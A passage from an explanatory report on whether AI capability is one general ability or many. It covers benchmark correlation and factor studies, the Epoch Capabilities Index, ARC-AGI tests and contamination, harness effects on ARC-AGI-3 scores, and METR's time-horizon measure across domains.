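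The leading laboratories could answer the question most directly by training two copies of a large model with equal compute, leaving all the programming practice out of one, and comparing them on legal work. This would be expensive, and competitors could learn from the result which training data are worth paying for. The laboratories have published little evidence of this kind from their largest training runs.

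## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

Laboratories and independent testers have published thousands of benchmark scores, including scores for the largest models. These can show whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared the order of the same models on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between any two. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

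### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores. At a rank correlation of 0.68, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about three times out of four.

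In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single general factor, *g*, that accounts for much of the variation across different tests.

Principal component analysis looks for such a dimension. It usually starts by rescaling the tests so that their scores have the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first component. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that is left. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at the same level *r*, the first component's share of the variation is:

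(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%, no more than any single test contributes. It rises to 60% if the tests all correlate at 0.5, and to 92% if they correlate at 0.9. Factor analysis is a related method that analyses only what the tests have in common, leaving out whatever is specific to each test, including measurement error. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

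In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark, from research-level mathematics to computer games, had a positive weight in it, and no small group of them dominated. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

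A general factor describes scores and need not correspond to anything inside the test taker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric" *g*, the statistical pattern, from "psychological" *g*, a single capacity that causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without the capacity. If every test draws on a large sample of many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate.

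### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works somewhat like chess ratings. Every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve:

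score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 120 should score 12%, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. A model at 180 should score 98%, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a better one. On multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score expected from guessing.

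Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions best fit the published scores. Tests can be placed on the same scale even if no model took all of them, as long as enough models took more than one. For example, if an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new model took tests 2 and 3, their scores on test 2 link tests 1 and 3, even though no model took both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

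Epoch AI's index has one dimension by design, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so the index alone is not evidence that capability has only one dimension. Burnham provides better evidence, finding that a model's index score predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks very well. The median correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46, but the correlations are high partly because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

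The single scale would not work if people took the same tests, because no one ranking of the tests by difficulty would fit both people and models. Most adults find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles fairly easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Even among models, two with nearly the same index score can differ considerably in how well they do real work.

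### Why factor studies found different structures

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an early factor analysis of language models, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which fits poorly with the idea of a single ability.

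Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The four groups of abilities they had expected didn't fit the data. The general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, while in people it is typically 0.45 to 0.50.

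This doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Models also don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which reduces measurement error. Ilić and Gignac noted these differences in breadth and reliability, and they left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

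The names of the tests were a poor guide to which scores were correlated. The lowest correlation in the data, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Scores on European history correlated at 0.94 with scores on a mixture of law, business ethics and philosophy.

The choice of tests and models explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of pure text prediction, on which instruction training can lower scores, while Ilić and Gignac included none. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Both scored above 3 on it and no other model scored above 1.1, so this pair accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores. In a sample of only 29 models, the effect of one company's training method can look like a separate ability.

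Researchers also use different rules for deciding how many factors are real. A strict method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would be expected to produce. By this rule, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found just one, in the scores of 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. Zhu notes that another team used looser rules on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight factors.

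### Uneven results in Chinese

*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing 304 models in Chinese. Its 207,843 questions covered 22 dimensions of ability, spanning subjects such as medicine, finance and law as well as reasoning and tool use. The average correlation between dimensions was only 0.26.

Fang and colleagues then recalculated the overall ranking with different weights. One version gave 60% to professional subjects, and another gave half to reasoning and mathematics. On average, the largest change in a model's rank was 11.4 places, compared with about five on older Chinese benchmarks. They call this severe instability, but 11 places is less than 4% of a list of 304 models. If the abilities were as loosely related as a correlation of 0.26 suggests, such drastic reweighting would probably have moved the models further.

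Some of the unevenness comes from the format required for answers. Models specialised for tool use averaged 74.8 in that domain, against 62.4 for commercial general-purpose models. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the specialised models' training on the exact format the tests required.

The questions may also explain the low correlation. Almost half were newly written and another fifth came from private industry cases, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. Many models did well on a standard Chinese benchmark (average 73.2) and poorly on the new specialist tasks (average 48.5). Perhaps scores rise together on famous benchmarks because every developer works on those. The specialist tasks may also have been harder, which would lower the scores but not necessarily the correlations between them.

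### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics much more than whether it passes a particular mathematics benchmark. A high score can mislead if the questions leaked into the training data or the answer key contains errors. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% of the publications offered any evidence of construct validity.

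Zhu tested whether four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps measure a distinct economic ability. If they do, they should form a factor of their own once the general trend over time is removed. They didn't form one under the rule Zhu had set before the analysis.

Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on these benchmarks from its scores on the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance. When he used prediction methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, although these methods were less accurate overall.

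The two results, which Zhu presents as a disagreement between tests of validity, are compatible if the benchmarks have some structure beyond a single dimension but that structure isn't specific to economic work. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more. A company choosing a model for office work therefore has little reason to treat these four scores as evidence of a separate ability. Zhu compared benchmarks only with one another, so his results can't show how well any of them predicts job performance.

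### The deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

In the "contingent" explanation, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work at once. AlphaGo seemed to fit this explanation, since it was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Progress seemed to fit the "deep" explanation better when language models trained only to predict web text began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

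Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent explanation in the second component. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". It was barely large enough to distinguish from noise, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding and multi-step work, which had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

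That was in late 2025. A year later a version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last. Either explanation can account for this. Anthropic may have started to invest more in mathematics, or a general improvement may have extended to mathematics.

Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent explanation, though he adds that they might spend this money even if skills transferred very well. If the deep explanation is right, models should improve at tasks that nobody has thought to train them on. Under the contingent explanation, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", and broad progress will last only as long as the investment does. Both explanations may be partly right, as the transfer experiments suggest, since they found some transfer but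 not everywhere.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators can measure generality without assuming an underlying intelligence, by defining it as average performance over a range of tasks. This definition is enough for choosing among existing models for known tasks, but predicting how the next model will do at a task that doesn't exist yet still requires knowing why scores on different tasks are correlated.

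### Removing the time trend

Scores on two unrelated skills will correlate strongly if both improve with each release. In the following invented example, two companies each release one model a year, and each model takes a tax test and a chess test.

| Year | Model | Tax score | Chess score | Tax, compared with that year's average | Chess, compared with that year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
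| 1 | A | 35 | 25 | +5 | +5 |
| 1 | B | 25 | 15 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 35 | +5 | −5 |
| 2 | D | 40 | 45 | −5 | +5 |
| 3 | E | 65 | 55 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | F | 55 | 65 | −5 | +5 |
| 4 | G | 80 | 85 | +5 | +5 |
| 4 | H | 70 | 75 | −5 | −5 |

The correlation between the tax and chess scores is 0.94, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variation. But among models from the same year, tax scores don't predict chess scores. The model that is better at tax is also better at chess in two of the years and worse in the other two. When each score is measured against that year's average, the correlation is exactly zero, and the first component's share falls to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests.

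Real benchmark scores are affected in the same way, though less severely. Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date alone had explained 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. Zhu made a similar adjustment to his 12 benchmarks. Kearns, whose result Zhu reports, instead adjusted for the number of parameters in an older collection of open models.

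| Study | What was removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A substantial general factor remained after both adjustments for date. The size of the drop is very uncertain, since Zhu's margin of error runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Krakauer also reports that the first component weakened over time, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the next six months. He attributes this to growing specialisation. But each figure is based on only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change.

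Removing the time trend does not necessarily isolate a single underlying ability, because models released in the same month still differ greatly in size and budget. A company with ten times the money can buy more data for law, mathematics and coding, so its model will beat a cheaper rival at all three even if the skills are unrelated. The adjustment can also remove too much. If one ability drove every score and rose steadily with each release, removing the time trend would also remove most of that ability's effect on the scores.

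### Data that could separate the explanations

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the general component. They should if the deep explanation is right, whereas the relationship should be much weaker if the contingent one is right. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make surprising failures seem more common than they are.

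A benchmark kept secret for several years would avoid part of this problem. Its designers could test each new model without publishing the questions, the subject or the scores, then release everything and continue testing with new questions of the same kind. If scores rose steadily during the secret years, the models must have gained the skill without anyone aiming at that test. If scores stayed flat and jumped soon after publication, developers had probably trained models specifically to improve on it. Developers would have to have no other reason to work on the subject, and testers would need to run the models without revealing the questions to the companies.

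Developers' records would be even more informative. A laboratory knows roughly how much data, compute and staff time it spent on each skill between one model and the next. If the deep explanation is right, skills that received almost none of these resources should have improved nearly as much as the rest, whereas if the contingent one is right, the skills that received more should have improved more. Comparing models from the same laboratory that have similar size and total compute but different training mixtures would also remove the budget differences that remain after adjusting for release date.

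## Tests built from unfamiliar problems

Because developers don't publish their training data, some researchers test models on problems that should not be in it. They may change a familiar problem slightly, which should lead a system that has only memorized the original to answer incorrectly. Or they may invent puzzles that each follow a different rule, so that memorizing earlier ones is little help.

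### Familiar problems with a change

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 of the primary-school word problems in GSM8K into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem. The strongest models scored about as well on the new versions as on the originals, and GPT-4o got about 95% on both.

Irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more. In the kiwi problem that Mitchell cites, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and got 185. On problems with remarks like this, GPT-4o's score fell to 63%. The score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 95% to 77%.

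The Apple researchers concluded that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data, which may be too harsh. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is usually a good guess, and the researchers didn't test people on the altered problems. The reasoning model also lost only a little over half as many points as GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show whether a model from late 2026 would make the same mistakes.

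In early 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. In a single run, 42 said to walk. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five chose to drive, the correct answer, every time. Some people also get the question wrong, since 71.5% of the 10,000 Opper surveyed chose to drive. By November Mollick no longer considered simple errors like this typical of the best models. But a correct answer to this question now means little, because the question became famous and newer models may well have been trained on the explanation.

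AI models can fail at a skill as familiar as reading an analogue clock, even without trick questions. In September 2025 Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test with 180 specially drawn clocks. People read 89% of them correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13%. By spring 2026 the best score was about 50%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Clocks in advertisements usually show about ten past ten, so a model could have seen many clocks but few different times. Both model scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

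### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that removes everything except the largest structure. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language, only ideas that young children have, such as objects and simple geometry.

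ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several steps. In one public task, a small key shows coloured shapes with different numbers of holes, and the solver must give each larger shape the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, tried the tasks on more than 400 people to make sure every task was solvable. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the average human solving time as 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

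For years, larger language models did little better on these puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% with a very expensive setting. Working through each puzzle at length helped far more than pretraining on more text had. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 took a little longer. The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% the following July.

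### Contamination and private test sets

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It lets a model score well by remembering. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by scoring models on secret tasks. To test commercial models, it has to send a "semi-private" set to the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. For competitions, it uses a fully private set that very few people can access.

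ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

Keeping a test's puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work. A model invents new tasks in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such tasks, nearly every secret puzzle would resemble something the model had practised.

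ARC Prize believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC Prize didn't explain in its prompt which colour each number stood for, yet the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The model had evidently seen ARC material. But the public tasks and their colours have been online since 2019, so this doesn't show that Google generated millions of imitations or how much practice raised the score.

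Specialised systems provide better evidence that practice on a narrow range of tasks can be enough to score well on these tests. Cognizant trained a tiny network of 75 million parameters only on ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, although it can only fill in grids. It scored only about 17% on the newer ARC-AGI-2.

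Specialised entries soon began to solve these tasks. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a four-billion-parameter model trained partly on synthetic puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, reports that the top entries repeatedly proposed, checked and revised their answers. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Leaked tasks can't easily explain that result. But a system designed for one kind of puzzle came within a few points of the best general-purpose models, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of broad ability.

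### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover what both keys do and work out that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner.

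A player's score depends on how many actions it takes, because ARC Prize wants to measure how much experience a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. People solved all 135 games, but OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

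At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 a month earlier. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize then examined 160 runs by two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which also scored below 1%. These models could see what single actions did, but they made poor guesses about the whole game, and familiar games misled them. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found out by its sixth step how to turn the container and pour paint, but it never worked out that it should line up the container to copy the picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout.

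### GPT-6 Astra and the test conditions

Some of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn, using only its past moves and brief notes. As the record grew, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

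ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's developer built for its customers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the foundation's December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher with the adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon about 48 points higher. The table combines figures from that article with the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* and its earlier announcements. The *Results* page doesn't name the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but its figures for the table's other three models from September onwards match the adapter scores.

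| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, high compute | 87.5% | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
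| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared the model's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two models used different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase in two months.

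Astra's score with the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with that harness. But the adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people played, because human players don't forget their reasoning after each move. Chollet explains in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that he accepts general settings any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. He has good reason to exclude such software, since Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had designed by hand, scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

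ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and averaged 52% fewer actions per level. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player out of ten, but the result still surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

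Astra did worse than people on another measure of efficiency, cost per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and used only the secret games, which number at most 110 of the 135, so the average was at least $170 a game. Human testers cost about $13 a game.

ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) likewise found the model impressive and the AGI claim unproven. He wrote that the main unknown was how robust Astra's new ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

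### Learning or practice?

The best evidence that Astra can learn new games is the notes it kept while playing. It used its own shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did, and the order of its planned moves. The secret games also differ from one another by design, so memorised solutions would be little use. ARC Prize checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also states that its harness settings do not specifically target the benchmark.

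Practice could still plausibly explain some of the gain. The best score rose from below 1% to 99.9% within about six months of ARC Prize publishing the format and 25 sample games. A developer could have generated thousands of similar games, and a computer can easily check whether a game has been won. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games with the official harness (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%), although ARC Prize regards the public ones as harder. This gap is only weak evidence of practice, since such scores can vary a lot from run to run.

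Inkling 2 Small, a less capable model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another less capable model, had a similar pattern in September. Being good at the grid puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games. Some of the gap may be due to the harness, which ARC Prize doesn't specify for these scores.

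The two explanations are less opposed than they seem. If a model practises thousands of different games and can then master an unfamiliar one in fewer moves than a person, it has learned something general about games. We can't tell from the scores how far this learning extends. A model would also have to explore to discover a company's unwritten accounting habits, but without levels, fixed rules or a signal for success.

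Scores are more informative on the day a new kind of test appears, because developers have had no chance to practise for it. So far, these first-day scores have been very low. o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but when ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize estimated that a cheaper setting of o3 would score about 4% on it. A year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop between tests was even steeper, from 77% to 0.37%, though the harness probably accounts for part of it. If the leading models of 2026 did well on the first day of another test that people find easy, it would be much harder to attribute their success to practice.

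### Whether critics keep moving the standard

Each time models master one version of ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation releases another that they fail. Some see this as a refusal to accept any result. *ARC-AGI-3* even describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target".

The reply is that each version measured only part of what Chollet means by intelligence. ARC-AGI-1 tested whether a system could infer a rule from examples chosen for it. It did not require the system to find its own information or decide what to aim for, as ARC-AGI-3 does. This defence is more credible because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before any system had beaten the test, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also defined beating the test in advance as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen, and it now accepts that Astra has reached that level.

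Chollet also proposed a standard that stays the same across versions of the test. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. New tests don't change this standard, as long as ordinary people can pass them.

ARC-AGI-4 may not meet that condition. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027 and wants it to test the ability to invent new ideas. Depending on the tasks, ordinary people might find the test hard too. In that case, a low score, unlike one on ARC-AGI-1, would not show that a model is below ordinary human ability.

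## Rates of progress in different domains

A model's weak domains can catch up with its strong ones, stay a fixed distance behind, or fall further back. To find out which is happening, researchers need a scale that works for proofs, computer programs and web forms. The most common choice is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

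### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from their fields, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

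ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

- *p* is the probability that the model completes the task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. METR's average slope is about 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. A model with a horizon of two hours should then complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Using a 50% threshold instead of 80% therefore makes the results look much more impressive, which is partly why Marcus objects to the measure.

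The horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

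Lee cites METR's time horizon estimates of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

These figures come almost entirely from software. In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and, separately, to Tesla's driving system, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

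| Domain | Examples | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics | METR's own tasks, GPQA, mock AIME exams | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Measured differently, by time between failures | About 20 months |

OSWorld consists of everyday desktop tasks that a model has to do by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The benchmark's designers blamed inaccurate mouse clicks for 75% of the failures they examined. Models were far behind on these tasks, but their horizon was growing about as fast as in software. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, which at four months per doubling is a delay of almost two years. This matches METR's estimate.

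Computer use was therefore staying a fixed number of doublings behind. Driving was falling further behind, because Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or 1.5-fold, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It also warned that its data included hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

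Some of the spread may arise because writing out their reasoning helps models more in some domains than in others. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models that had to answer immediately, and found that these horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the domain. That is slower than METR's rate, but the range is narrower. Several domains had only a few benchmarks, so the differences between them may be noise.

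### Why the estimates are noisy

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so a different choice of tasks was enough to change the estimated doubling time by about 20%.

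Long tasks cause the most trouble for these measurements. The enlarged collection had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. A model's limit is also hard to locate when the model can do nearly all the tasks. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee reports that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

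Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and its human testers are a small, biased sample. METR has acknowledged much of the first point. If its choice of self-contained, automatically scored tasks lengthened every model's time horizon by the same factor, the estimated doubling time would still be right. But the choice could also distort the trend, because developers can easily train models on such tasks.

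A tenfold increase in time horizon also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, but if difficulty also rises little over a similar range in computer use, models stuck at a two-minute horizon there could appear to catch up very suddenly.

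Another problem in comparing domains is that success rates fall more steeply with task length in some than in others. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate models' answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from nearly the full range of American occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in software. But success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to 70% in a little over a year.

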